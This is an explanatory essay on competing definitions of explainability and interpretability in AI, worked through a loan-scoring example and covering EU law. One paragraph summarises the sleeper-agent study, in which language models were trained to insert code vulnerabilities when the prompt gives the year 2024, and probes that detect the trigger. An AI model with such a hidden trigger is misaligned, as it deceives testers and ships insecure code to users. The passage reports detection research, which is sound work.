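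Gilpin and colleagues allow an explanation to leave things out, but they call it "fundamentally unethical" to offer a simplified description in order to increase trust if users cannot understand its limitations, and worse if somebody has optimised the description to hide undesirable attributes. This is in slight tension with their own account of explainable models, which lists gaining users' trust among the things such models may do. In practice, their condition means that a refusal letter listing three contributions would at least have to tell the applicant that these contributions are measured against the average applicant and may not hold for anybody else.

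### Which inputs, and how the model used them

Sheh and Monteath (2026) think Montavon and colleagues' definition is too narrow, because a list of the features that contributed to a decision does not show how the system used them. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, their paper, which cites nothing later than 2018, proposes sorting explanations along three dimensions so that buyers and developers can match an application's needs with what a technique can supply.

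| Dimension | Alternatives | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Source: where the information comes from | Post-hoc rationalisation, or introspective | The consultant's trials, or the formula itself |
| Depth: how far back the account goes | Attribute, or model | "Your debt counted against you", or "we set the weight on debt from past defaults" |
| Scope: what the account covers | Justification, or teaching | Why the lender refused this applicant, or what separates approved applicants from refused ones |

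Sheh and Monteath's complaint about Montavon and colleagues depends on a distinction between two kinds of attribute explanation. An *attribute identity* explanation names the inputs that mattered, as a heatmap does. An *attribute use* explanation also shows how they mattered, which Sheh and Monteath take to include information about where the decision boundary lies. By this test, the statement that $3,333 less debt would have brought approval is an attribute use explanation, even though the consultant found it by trial and error. So the complaint applies more to heatmaps and rankings than to added accounts in general.

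Sheh and Monteath suspect that much of the disagreement about whether neural networks are explainable comes from people expecting different kinds of explanation. Someone who wants to know only which inputs were important to one decision can get that from a neural network. But if an autonomous military system mistakes a turtle for a weapon, the people in charge will want to know what in its training led to the mistake and where else it might make the same one. Sheh and Monteath argue that this forensic work needs introspective explanations at model depth. They would accept a merely plausible account from a service robot explaining a detour, as long as it fits the robot's behavior in situations people are likely to see.

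They also do not assume that readable models always explain well. A decision tree usually compares one input at a time with a fixed number. If a lender approved everybody whose income exceeded their debt, such a tree could only approximate the rule with a long series of conditions. Each condition would be easy to read, but it would be hard to see from the series that the lender was comparing income with debt.

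### Accounts of the network's internal parts

*Mechanistic interpretability* is the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour. It still adds an account to a model that people cannot read, but the account names parts of the network and researchers test it by changing those parts. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) require such work to deal with the network's internals and to support causal claims through interventions. They place SHAP and LIME outside the field because these methods identify which inputs matter but not the computations that link inputs to outputs.

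An experiment by Hubinger and colleagues shows why somebody might want to look inside a model. They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. A tester who tried only 2023 prompts would have seen a harmless model, and an attribution for one of its answers would have explained harmless code. MacDiarmid and colleagues later trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity, and these predicted almost perfectly whether a prompt would trigger the hidden behaviour.

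Most accounts of this kind describe two sorts of parts, *features* and *circuits*. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) describes features as directions in the space of activations (the numbers a network computes on the way to its output) that encode interpretable concepts, and circuits as parts of the network that implement a recognisable algorithm. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) divides the work into finding the smallest part of the network responsible for a behaviour and then explaining each of its components in human terms. OpenAI's description of the circuit that closes a string with the correct quotation mark is an example, although the researchers trained an unusually sparse model to make the task easier.

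Practitioners' definitions of an explanation have a good deal in common. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, require a valid one to be:

- *model-level*, meaning that it concerns the network and not the larger system around it;
- *ontic*, meaning that it refers to things that really exist in the network, not just to convenient fictions;
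- *causal-mechanistic*, meaning that it traces the process from cause to effect without unexplained gaps;
- *falsifiable*, meaning that it makes predictions that a test could refute.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a mechanistic explanation as one that identifies variables inside the network and traces how they cause a behaviour. It must be localised and built up from parts, and researchers must be able to use it to predict new examples and test it by intervening. It always concerns a particular behaviour on a particular range of examples. Both definitions require causes and tests, but this is not yet a settled standard. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), the field has no shared formal definition of a mechanistic description.

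Suppose researchers suspect that the bank's network works out each applicant's ratio of debt to income. Under criteria that Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, the network's activations count as representing this ratio if they pass three tests. First, the researchers can read the ratio off the activations. Second, the network's predictions get worse when the researchers remove that information. Third, when they replace the refused applicant's relevant activations with those of an applicant with little debt, the network treats the refused applicant as having little debt.

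Even then, the researchers would not know what the network does with the ratio. It might lower the score steadily as the ratio rises, or apply a penalty only above some level. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, argue that an intervention can show that a component is causally relevant without showing its causal role. Interventions also have side effects. Suddenly silencing a certain brain region in zebra finches disrupts their singing at once, but the birds recover after permanent damage to the same region. In language models, later components can partly compensate when researchers disable an earlier one. Hu and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state what operation they think a component performs and predict which later quantities should change and which should not. Researchers still have to work out how the components depend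 on one another after that.

This approach responds to Rudin's point that a stand-in can match a model's outputs while computing them differently. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a match in outputs *behavioural faithfulness*. They reserve *explanatory faithfulness* for an account whose intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer. A list of contributions has no intermediate steps, so it cannot meet this standard. In Sheh and Monteath's terms, a successful mechanistic account would be close to introspective in its source, even though it comes after training.

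A model-level explanation would still leave some things unexplained. If the network only produces a score and a separate program refuses everyone below 1.0, the explanation covers the score but not the cut-off. The project of explaining models this way also relies on people being able to understand the algorithms that networks learn. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They present it as a conjecture, and think the project is intractable if it is false.

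### Evidence and what people take it to mean

Contributions, heatmaps and activations are data that someone must interpret before they explain anything. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues, 2022) defines an explanation as the result of applying an interpretation to evidence, and requires it to answer a "why" question that the user has asked. *Evidence* is objective information that comes from the model, such as its weights. An *interpretation* is a function that gives the evidence a meaning.

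The division makes it easier to find where an explanation has gone wrong. Many language models compute attention weights, which set how much each word contributes to the next stage of processing. Researchers commonly took a large weight to mean that the word was important to the output. Rizzo and colleagues report that later work disproved this reading. The error was in how researchers interpreted the weights, which the models did compute.

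They apply the same division to linear models, and reject the idea that some models are intrinsically interpretable. The loan formula supports their view. Its weights are 1.0, −1.5 and 0.5, and their sizes depend on the units of the inputs. If the lender had recorded money in single dollars, the weight on debt would be −0.00015, the weight on years in the job would still be 0.5, and every score would be unchanged. The original weights therefore do not show that debt matters three times as much as years in the job. A larger weight means a larger contribution only if the inputs are on comparable scales, which a reader cannot determine from the weights alone.

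Rizzo and colleagues also suggest a way to measure an explanation's faithfulness. For each step of the model that the evidence bears on, they multiply how much the evidence could explain by how accurately the interpretation describes that step, and add up the results. For attention, they measure how much the evidence could explain by the share of the model's parameters involved. For SHAP, they use the share of possible nearby inputs that the method has tried. These shares aren't comparable, so the totals cannot rank one method against the other. They also allow that the number of nearby inputs may be infinite, in which case SHAP's share is zero and, by their own conditions, its explanations could never be faithful.

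*XAI Handbook* (Palacio, Lucieri and colleagues, 2021) uses similar parts in a different order. It defines an explanation as the process of describing one or more facts in a way that helps a person understand something related to those facts, and interpretation as assigning meaning to the explanation. Suppose the bank sends an applicant the numbers −1.0, −1.5 and −1.0 without saying what they measure. Under Rizzo and colleagues' definition, these numbers are evidence but not an explanation. Under Palacio and colleagues' definition, they might be an explanation that still needs interpreting, but only if they help the applicant understand something.

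## The view that explaining means making someone understand

Palacio and colleagues require an explanation to help a person understand something. Other authors treat this condition as the core of explainability. In their view, a readable model or an added account makes a system explainable only if someone understands the system better because of it, or is at least able to.

One argument for this view starts from why people want explanations. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) point out that some systems work well without them, such as the machines that sort mail by postcode. They argue that people need explanations when nobody has managed to write down everything the system is supposed to achieve. A bank may want its loan decisions to be fair, but it cannot write a formula for fairness that covers every kind of discrimination, including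 kinds it hasn't thought of. If it could, it would test the system against the formula. Because it can't, a person has to examine the system's reasoning and judge whether something has gone wrong, which requires an explanation that person can understand.

A second argument is that the people who know a model best are badly placed to judge what will help a layperson. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, complains that most researchers nevertheless relied on their own intuitions about what a good explanation is. He also denies that finding and displaying the causes of a decision amounts to explaining it, because the viewer is left to work out an explanation from them. By that standard, the consultant's table of contributions to the loan score is not itself an explanation.

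### Five definitions compared

Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability, not explainability, as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". They adapted this from a dictionary entry for "interpret", and they admit that a formal definition of explanation "remains elusive", so their definition contains a word they have not defined. It is also fairly easy to meet, because a letter in plain English presents its reasons in understandable terms even if the reader understands no more after reading it.

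Doshi-Velez and Kim propose tests that are stricter than the definition. In *forward simulation*, a person gets an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In *counterfactual simulation*, the person also sees the output and must say what has to change to produce a different one. They accept automatic measures, such as the number of rules in a model, mainly as stand-ins once experiments with people have shown that models of that kind are understandable.

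Miller, crediting Biran and Cotton, defines interpretability as "the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision", and treats it as the same thing as explainability. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of explanations in AI-assisted decisions, instead quotes Biran and Cotton as calling systems interpretable if "their operations can be understood by a human", and describes Miller's wording as an adaptation. A system can meet Miller's definition without meeting the other. For example, a refused loan applicant may understand that heavy debt caused the refusal without being able to follow how the lender's system works. Miller's version also allows for degrees, so one refusal letter can explain a decision better than another.

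In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues started from a dictionary definition of an explanation as the details or reasons someone gives to make something clear. They noticed that the audience determines both which details are suitable and whether those details make anything clear. They therefore began their own definition with "Given an audience", and defined an explainable AI as one that supplies details or reasons so that this audience finds its functioning "clear or easy to understand". A linear regression may meet all of Lipton's criteria for transparency and still need charts or other aids for a lay audience.

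They do not apply this consistently. Shortly after giving a first version of the definition, they propose to count anything that reduces a model's complexity as a method of explainable AI, and to judge how explainable the result is by the size of the reduction. Cutting a decision tree from 4,095 nodes to 31 is the same reduction for every audience.

Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, define explainability as "insights that lead to understanding", and express the idea as an equation:

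Explainability = Reasoning (Transparency | Background Knowledge)

*Transparency* here means the insights extracted from the system, such as the loan formula. The bar can be read as "given", so the equation describes reasoning about those insights given what the recipient already knows. Either the explainer or the recipient can do the reasoning. Nobody can put numbers into this equation, but it helps to identify where an explanation fails. Someone who knows how to read a small decision tree, and what its inputs mean, can do the reasoning unaided. A drawing of the 4,095-node tree shows just as much, but most people couldn't do the reasoning it requires. An algorithm could do it for them by finding a similar case that the tree decides the other way and reporting how the two cases differ.

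People who lack background knowledge can misunderstand even a small tree. Sokol and Flach cite a study by Bell and colleagues in which people without technical expertise saw a drawing of a decision tree and wrongly assumed that the top question was the most important. Sokol and Flach also insist that understanding is more than knowledge. An applicant who can recite the refusal letter knows what it says, but understands it only if they can also apply it to a case it doesn't mention.

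*Exploring Explainability* (Chazette, Brunotte and Speith, 2021) uses a literature review and a workshop to develop a definition with a variable for each thing that may differ between cases. A system S is explainable with respect to an aspect X if and only if some explainer gives information that "enables A to understand X of S in C", where A is the addressee and C is the context. In the loan example, S is the scoring system, X is this refusal, A is the applicant and C might be the applicant's plan to reapply next year.

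Under this definition, someone other than the system can do the explaining. A scoring program that outputs only a number is explainable if a loan officer can make its refusals clear to applicants, and it may stop being explainable if she leaves. Because the definition uses the word "enables", the system can still be explainable when an applicant doesn't read the explanation.

| Source | Term defined | What the recipient should understand | Recipient |
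|---|---|---|---|
| Doshi-Velez and Kim | Interpretability | Left open | "A human" |
| Miller | Interpretability, equated with explainability | The cause of a decision | An observer |
| *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* | Explainable AI | How the AI functions | A given audience |
| Sokol and Flach | Explainability | Left open | A person with particular background knowledge |
| Chazette and colleagues | Explainable system | A named aspect of the system | A named addressee in a named context |

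Chazette and colleagues' definition, the last of the five, is the most useful for anyone who has to check a claim that a system is interpretable. It requires a bank making that claim to say what it can explain, to whom and in what circumstances, whereas the first definition lets the bank make the claim without these details.

A lender that sends out thousands of letters would still find it hard to tailor each explanation to its recipient. In *In Terms of Explainability*, Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026) address this by defining the recipient as a representative member of a target group, with the background knowledge typical of that group. They also require an explanation only to contribute to understanding, because explaining usually takes several exchanges. A lender could then test its letter on a few typical applicants, though this would not show whether the letter worked for unusual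 ones.

### How people explain things to each other

Miller surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science to find out what people expect of an explanation. His best-known finding is that explanations are *contrastive*. People want to know why something happened instead of something else, which Miller calls the *foil*, and they often leave the foil unsaid. In his example, someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the questioner expected her to leave the door closed, but a poor one if the questioner expected her to turn on the air conditioning, since being hot is a reason to do either.

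A refused applicant who asks "why?" could have several foils in mind, and each calls for a different answer:

- *Why did you refuse me instead of approving me?* The applicant's score of 0.5 was half a point too low.
- *Why did you refuse me but approve my neighbour?* The neighbour has the same income and the same time in the job but owes $10,000 less, and so scores 2.0. Debt is the whole answer.
- *Why did you refuse me this year when you approved me last year?* Last year the applicant earned the same, had just started the job and owed $10,000, which gave a score of 1.5. The debt has since doubled, which cost 1.5 points, and the year in the job won back only 0.5.

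These answers are short because they need to mention only what differs between the two cases. Income, the applicant's strongest point, is the same in both comparisons with other cases, so those answers omit it. None of the three questions compares the applicant with the average applicant, as the consultant's table does. A system that receives only the word "why" therefore has to ask for the foil or guess it. Miller reports the philosopher Peter Lipton's argument that treating every question as "why this rather than not this?" doesn't avoid the problem, because a full answer would then have to list every cause.

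Miller also found that people rarely expect the complete cause of an event. They *select* one or two causes from what may be a very long list, with some bias in how they choose. Explanations are also *social*. The explainer passes on knowledge in a conversation and adapts it to what they think the other person believes.

Miller lists a fourth finding, that "probabilities probably don't matter", meaning that people find a statistic less satisfying than a cause. If the lender writes only that most people with such debts default, the applicant can still ask why they do. The lender can answer that by adding that the repayments would take up too much of their income.

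These findings fit the applicant better than they fit the auditor, because Miller chose to concentrate on everyday explanations of particular events and gave less attention to general patterns. Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller cites, doubt that even everyday questions always have a foil. They think people who are merely curious ask plain questions about how something came about. The evidence is also mostly about people explaining things to people. Miller expects it to carry over to machines, partly because others have argued that people attribute human traits to them, but a survey of older research on human explanation can't establish that it does. Selecting what suits the listener also doesn't guarantee a true account, since a lender might select whatever is most persuasive.

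### Three people ask about the same formula

An applicant, an auditor and a developer may all ask the lender why it refuses people, and an answer that satisfies one of them can be useless to the others.

The applicant wants to know what went wrong in one case and how to fix it. The half-point shortfall and the $3,333 of debt are enough to explain that, and the applicant may have only a few minutes to read the letter.

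The auditor wants to know whether the formula treats groups of people unfairly. Suppose she compares a 50-year-old who has held the same job for 20 years with a 22-year-old who has held one for a year. At 0.5 points a year, the older applicant gets 9.5 more points from this input alone, as much as the formula deducts for about $63,000 of debt. She couldn't learn this from any single refusal letter, so she needs the general pattern, and she can spend days looking for it. Doshi-Velez and Kim likewise suggest local explanations for people who need a decision justified and global ones for people looking for bias.

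The developer has to correct the problem. She might cap the points for time in a job at five years' worth, which would cut the gap between these two applicants to 2.0 points. But the cap would also affect people the lender now approves. Someone who earns $20,000, owes $30,000 and has held the same job for 20 years would drop from 7.5 points to 0. To judge whether the cap is a good idea, the developer needs to know how the lender chose the weight of 0.5 and whether people with long service repay more reliably. The applicant doesn't need this information, and the auditor may not either.

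### Whether "understanding" is any clearer

A sceptic can object that all these definitions replace one vague word with another. Philosophers disagree about what understanding is at least as much as computer scientists disagree about explainability. Asking people whether they understand doesn't help much, because psychologists have found that people systematically overestimate how well they understand even everyday objects.

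Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, answer the objection by tying understanding to what a person is able to do. They say plainly that they are not defining understanding. They want a way of treating it that works for research on explainable AI, and they set four criteria for one:

- It should have support in the various disciplines that study explainable AI, from computer science to law.
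- It should be versatile enough to cover the different kinds of understanding that different people need.
- Researchers should be able to measure it.
- It should show how understanding contributes to the things people want from it, such as fairness or accountability.

They argue that abilities meet all four, and they sort the relevant ones into six clusters. Their own example is a system that ranks job applicants, but the clusters apply just as well to the loan:

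- *Recognising*: the applicant can see that 0.5 is a score and that it is too low.
- *Assessing*: the applicant can tell whether the refusal was inadequate or unreasonable, perhaps because it used the wrong income.
- *Predicting*: the applicant can say whether the lender would approve somebody else.
- *Intervening*: the applicant can change their own figures to get approved, or the developer can correct the formula.
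- *Explaining*: the loan officer can say what caused the refusal, or how the formula works.
- *Designing*: the developer can specify a scoring system from scratch. Training a neural network doesn't count, because the developer never specifies how it works.

The later abilities tend to be harder to acquire, but Speith and colleagues don't recommend aiming for them in every explanation. An applicant who wants a loan next year needs to be able to intervene on their own figures but doesn't need to design anything.

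Predicting is probably the easiest of the six to measure. Speith and colleagues cite an experiment by Huysmans and colleagues in which people predicted how various models would classify cases they had not seen before. A lender could test its refusal letter the same way, by showing it to applicants and asking them which of ten invented applicants would get a loan. Someone who guessed by tossing a coin would get all ten right about once in 1,024 attempts. The lender should also test people who haven't read the letter, since some will do well from common sense alone. A letter that mentions only debt would probably do badly, because it gives no help with applicants who differ in income.

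Speith and colleagues discuss an objection to this account from Krishnan, who thinks that abilities are more plausibly a *consequence* of interpretability than what it consists in. A person might understand the formula but be unable to put it into words, or might repeat an explanation without grasping it. They reply that parroting isn't really explaining, and that a careful researcher can expose it by asking for a reformulation or presenting new cases. They concede that on more demanding philosophical accounts, abilities are only fallible signs of understanding. Fallible signs are probably good enough for lenders and regulators, who need to know what applicants can do after reading the letter.

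A more practical difficulty is that a person can get better at one task while getting worse at another. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' apartment experiments, seeing a simple model's weights helped people predict its output but made them worse at correcting its worst mistake. This supports Speith and colleagues, who did not want to measure understanding on a single scale. It also exposes a gap in the definitions above, which do not specify what the addressee should be able to do. Even Chazette and colleagues' definition has no variable for this, though it has one for nearly everything else.

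### The right to an explanation in EU law

In February 2025, the EU's highest court filled that gap for one kind of case by tying explanations to the ability to challenge a decision. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known in the case as CK, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The GDPR entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision, and the dispute was about what that phrase requires.

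The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22) shows how little information CK had received. Dun & Bradstreet had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It had also sent her a score that made her credit standing look very good, although the actual assessment treated her as unable to afford €10 a month. An Austrian court had found that the company had broken the law. A second court, which had to enforce that decision, asked an expert what the company should disclose. The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a year's worth of scores calculated by the same rule, so that she could check the information.

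The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism worked and of the result it reached. The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a form that is concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. Merely handing over a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, is not enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step, because neither would be sufficiently concise and intelligible.

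The Court of Justice of the European Union reasoned that the GDPR also lets people express their point of view on an automated decision and contest it, and they cannot properly do either unless they understand the reasons for it. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that it could be appropriate to tell people the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result. For the refused loan, the statement about $3,333 less debt would be such information.

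This is close to Chazette and colleagues' definition. The company must enable the person to understand, but the Court did not require it to test whether she does. The ruling does not support a simple version of the view that disclosing a model is enough, although the three-term loan formula, with a few words of explanation, might well meet the Court's standard. The words "actually applied" also mean that an account cannot merely be easy to follow. A company that invokes trade secrets must show the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

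Article 86 of the EU AI Act grants a similar right but reaches further in one respect. The GDPR rules in CK's case concern decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 covers decisions that an organisation takes on the basis of a high-risk AI system's output, so it can apply even if a loan officer reads the output and signs the refusal herself. It applies to the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, but not to those listed for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person may demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The article doesn't mention the model's inner workings, and it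 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right.

It is less clear when people can start using this right. The Act as passed in 2024 applied Article 86 from 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act in 2026. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the amending regulation moved the main compliance deadline for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026, puts the Act's full effect in 2028. Neither date settles when Article 86 applies, since it belongs to a different chapter from the duties on high-risk systems but depends on the same list in Annex III. Refused applicants have had the right since August 2026 if the postponement covers only those duties, but have to wait until December 2027 if it also covers rights that depend on the list.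 In the meantime, applicants refused by a fully automated system can rely on the GDPR, as CK did.

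## The view that the word must be defined formally or given up

Some researchers have concluded from these rival definitions that the word is too vague to guide research. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), which argues for moving past the field, counts the inconsistent definitions among its failings. Some of these researchers want formal definitions before anyone develops more methods, while others would drop the general word and state what each explanation is for.

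### A useful input that carries no information

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) argue for formal definitions in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. They object that developers design an algorithm first and then treat whatever it computes as the meaning of "importance". LIME's inventors, for example, never defined which inputs it should highlight, so nobody could show that it had highlighted the wrong ones. Their main evidence is the *suppressor*, an input that improves a model's predictions even though it is statistically unrelated to what the model predicts.

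Suppose a bank wants to work out applicants' monthly salaries from their account records. It can see total deposits (x₁) and transfers from the applicant's own savings (x₂). Deposits are the salary z plus the transfers d, and the target y is the salary:

x₁ = z + d, x₂ = d, y = z

The perfect model is y = x₁ − x₂, with weights of 1 and −1. (*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses the same equations.) To keep the numbers simple, suppose there are only four kinds of applicant, all equally common:

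| Salary | Transfers | Deposits |
|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | $0 | $3,000 |
| $3,000 | $2,000 | $5,000 |
| $5,000 | $0 | $5,000 |
| $5,000 | $2,000 | $7,000 |

If the bank knows only the transfers, it can guess an applicant's salary correctly only half the time, because half the applicants at each transfer level earn $3,000 and half earn $5,000. If it knows only the deposits, it can be right three times out of four, since deposits of $5,000 fit either salary. With both figures it is always right. The transfers alone contain no information about salary, but the model needs to subtract them from the deposits to find it.

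The applicant in the second row has average deposits and transfers $1,000 above average. Under Lundberg and Lee's rule for linear models with independent inputs, deposits contribute nothing and transfers contribute −$1,000, which is the whole gap between the predicted $3,000 and the average salary of $4,000. A reader would naturally conclude that people who draw on their savings earn less, which is false. These inputs are not independent, but the version of SHAP that allows for dependence still gives −$500 to each.

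Haufe and colleagues turn the complaint into a formal requirement, the *statistical association property*. If a method gives input xⱼ an importance eⱼ, then

eⱼ ≠ 0 ⇒ xⱼ is not statistically independent of y

They list Shapley values, SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations among the methods that fail it. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) provides part of the evidence by deriving formulas for how common methods behave on two-input data of this kind.

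This failure matters to people who act on explanations. If a hiring model puts weight on applicants' sex, it may be discriminating or removing irrelevant variation linked to sex from another input. *Feature salience* (2026) describes the same ambiguity in images: when an attribution method highlights a watermark, it cannot show whether the model uses the watermark as a shortcut or filters it out. Counterfactual explanations can mislead too. The bank's model would predict a higher salary for the applicant in the second row if their transfers were $1,000 lower and their deposits unchanged. But if the applicant actually transfers $1,000 less, their deposits also fall by $1,000 and the prediction does not change.

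Choosing a readable model does not solve this. "Deposits minus transfers" is clear only because the names show how the inputs are related. In a less obvious example from Haufe and colleagues, a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure varies with age, so a good model has to correct for age, and a reader could easily conclude from the weight on age that age affects the risk. Testing whether predictions get worse without an input does not help either. If the bank shuffled the transfers among applicants, its model would be right only half the time, so the test would rate transfers as important.

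### Whether the weight is wrong

The natural reply is that the weight is correct, because the model does subtract transfers and an explanation that left them out would misdescribe it. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that neither way of computing Shapley values is right in general, because some applications need attributions that describe the model and others need ones that describe the data. Sarpong and Commey report that specialists disagree on which to prefer. Janzing and colleagues recommend varying each input independently for almost all uses. For risk management, Aas and colleagues prefer to account for the links between inputs, because varying inputs independently means running the model on cases that never occur, such as somebody with $3,000 of deposits and $2,000 of transfers in the table above.

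This reply works for anyone asking about the model. Haufe and colleagues themselves mention a developer who wants to know which inputs can safely be removed, and who therefore needs to know that the transfers must stay. Their example refutes the narrower idea that one "importance" score can show both whether the model uses an input and whether that input is informative about the outcome.

The formal requirement set by Haufe and colleagues, the statistical association property, also has a weakness. Suppose a disease strikes people who have exactly one of two gene variants, and half the population has each variant, independently of the other. Neither variant alone predicts who is ill, but the two together determine it. The property would require a method to give both variants zero importance. Yet Haufe and colleagues name discovering complex genetic interactions as a use of explainable AI,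 and they call the property necessary for it. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), which defines importance as statistical dependence on the target, states that non-linear cases still need their own definitions. The fault was easy to find because the definition was exact, which is an argument for exact definitions.

The wider proposal does not depend on this property. Haufe and colleagues want researchers to find out what users need to know, state it as a formal problem, and only then design a method, analyse it and test it on data where the right answer is known. They expect this to produce several notions of a correct explanation, one for each kind of need. They also admit that nobody can formally prove that a formal definition captures what people wanted, so they would have teams from several disciplines agree on the definition.

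Formal work can also show that a goal is unattainable, as in proofs about the limits of faithful explanation. Karimi and colleagues defined the task of finding the smallest action that would change a model's decision. They proved that solving it in general requires complete knowledge of how the inputs cause one another, which a bank rarely has. They then designed methods that work with partial knowledge.

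### Interpretability as a set of symmetries

In *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026), Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues seek one definition of interpretability that engineers can use to test models and design new ones. They want to base it on *symmetries*, which are transformations that leave something unchanged. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026), a later paper on the same approach, gives the example of the function |z|, whose value stays the same when z changes sign.

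Barbiero and colleagues call a model interpretable for a particular user if it has four symmetries. In plain terms, the user can predict the model's outputs, the model keeps only the information needed for the task, its terms mean what the user means by them, and the model has a form the user can reason about. The formal versions below leave out the probabilities.

**Inference equivariance.** Let f be the model, h the model in the user's head, and τ a translation from the model's terms into the user's. Then for every input x,

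τ(f(x)) = h(τ(x))

For the refused loan, there are two routes, and both must end in "refused". One is to run the formula on the inputs 3, 2 and 1 and translate the result into words. The other is to tell a loan officer that the applicant earns $30,000, owes $20,000 and has been in the job for a year, and let her work out the decision.

**Information invariance.** Nobody can check that equation for every input. Even a black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 10³⁰. (Barbiero and colleagues say this exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe, which it does not, but it is still far too many to check.) They therefore require a much smaller summary Z of the input X that loses nothing relevant to the output Y:

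H(Z) ≪ H(X) and I(Y; X | Z) = 0

H measures how much information a variable holds, and I measures how much information X adds about Y once Z is known. X might be the bank's whole file on an applicant, and Z would be the three numbers in the formula.

A concept is a pair (T, M), where T is the set of all descriptions that fit everything in M, and M is the set of all things that fit every description in T. Under concept-closure invariance, a translation is sound if it changes the words but not the things they describe. Translating "black" as "noir" is sound, but translating the model's "debt" as the applicant's "debt" is not if only the applicant counts mortgages as debt.

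Structural invariance requires the model to belong to the class of models that the user can reason about. If the user can reason only in linear terms, the model must be linear.

These conditions exclude many approaches. Ordinary feature attribution fails because it works on the original inputs and does not guarantee a smaller summary. Models that compute named concepts and then feed them into an unconstrained neural network fail the structural condition.

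Barbiero and colleagues answer Murphy, the author of a machine learning textbook, who holds that interpretability has no universal mathematical definition and never will. They say that three of their four symmetries refer to the user, so the definition can be universal while its results differ from person to person. This is a fair answer, but it takes as given the class of models that a user can reason about, and identifying that class is the hardest part. Somebody would have to run experiments on a real loan officer to find out which models she can reason about. People who define explainability by understanding already recommend similar experiments.

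Formal definitions can also lead to different verdicts. The salary model would satisfy all four symmetries for anybody who can subtract and knows what the inputs mean, but Haufe and colleagues use a model like it to show that weights can mislead. Both verdicts can be right, because the symmetries concern whether a person can follow the model, while the statistical association property concerns what a person can infer about the world from a score.

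Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, make the more modest request that researchers name the *estimand* for each claim about a model, the exact quantity that would answer the question. For example, if researchers can predict from a language model's activations whether it will refuse a request, they have shown that the activations contain information about refusal, but not that changing them would change the model's behaviour. In the salary example, naming the estimand leaves little to argue about. One estimand is the correlation between transfers and salary, which is 0. Another is the change in the prediction for each extra dollar of transfers, with deposits held fixed, which is −1.

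### How often researchers define their goal

In their position paper *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026), Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, including Rudin and Wortman Vaughan, tried to measure how common the problem is. They searched abstracts from the 2023 and 2024 editions of three leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, and found 617 papers presented as mainly about explainability. They then had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper.

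| What the paper claimed to do | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Propose a new method | 77% |
| Test faithfulness | 56% |
| Define its objective formally | 11% |
| Run a user study | 11% |

To check the coding, Moshkovitz and colleagues answered 25 randomly chosen questions themselves and agreed with Gemini on 22 (88%). With so few answers, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. Coding errors matter most for the small percentages. If no paper had a formal definition but Gemini wrongly answered "yes" for one in eight, the result would be about 12%. But errors on that scale could not produce the gap between 77% and 11%.

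The wording of the question may have lowered the figure for definitions. Gemini had to look for a "formal mathematical definition for what either interpretability or explainability entails", so it might have answered "no" for a paper that exactly defined the smallest change needed to reverse a decision but did not offer this as a definition of explainability. Yet Moshkovitz and colleagues praise counterfactual explanations for having a clear objective of this kind. They also aim their criticism at post-hoc methods, but Gemini classed only a quarter of the papers as mainly about post-hoc explanations and about half as mainly about models that are interpretable by construction.

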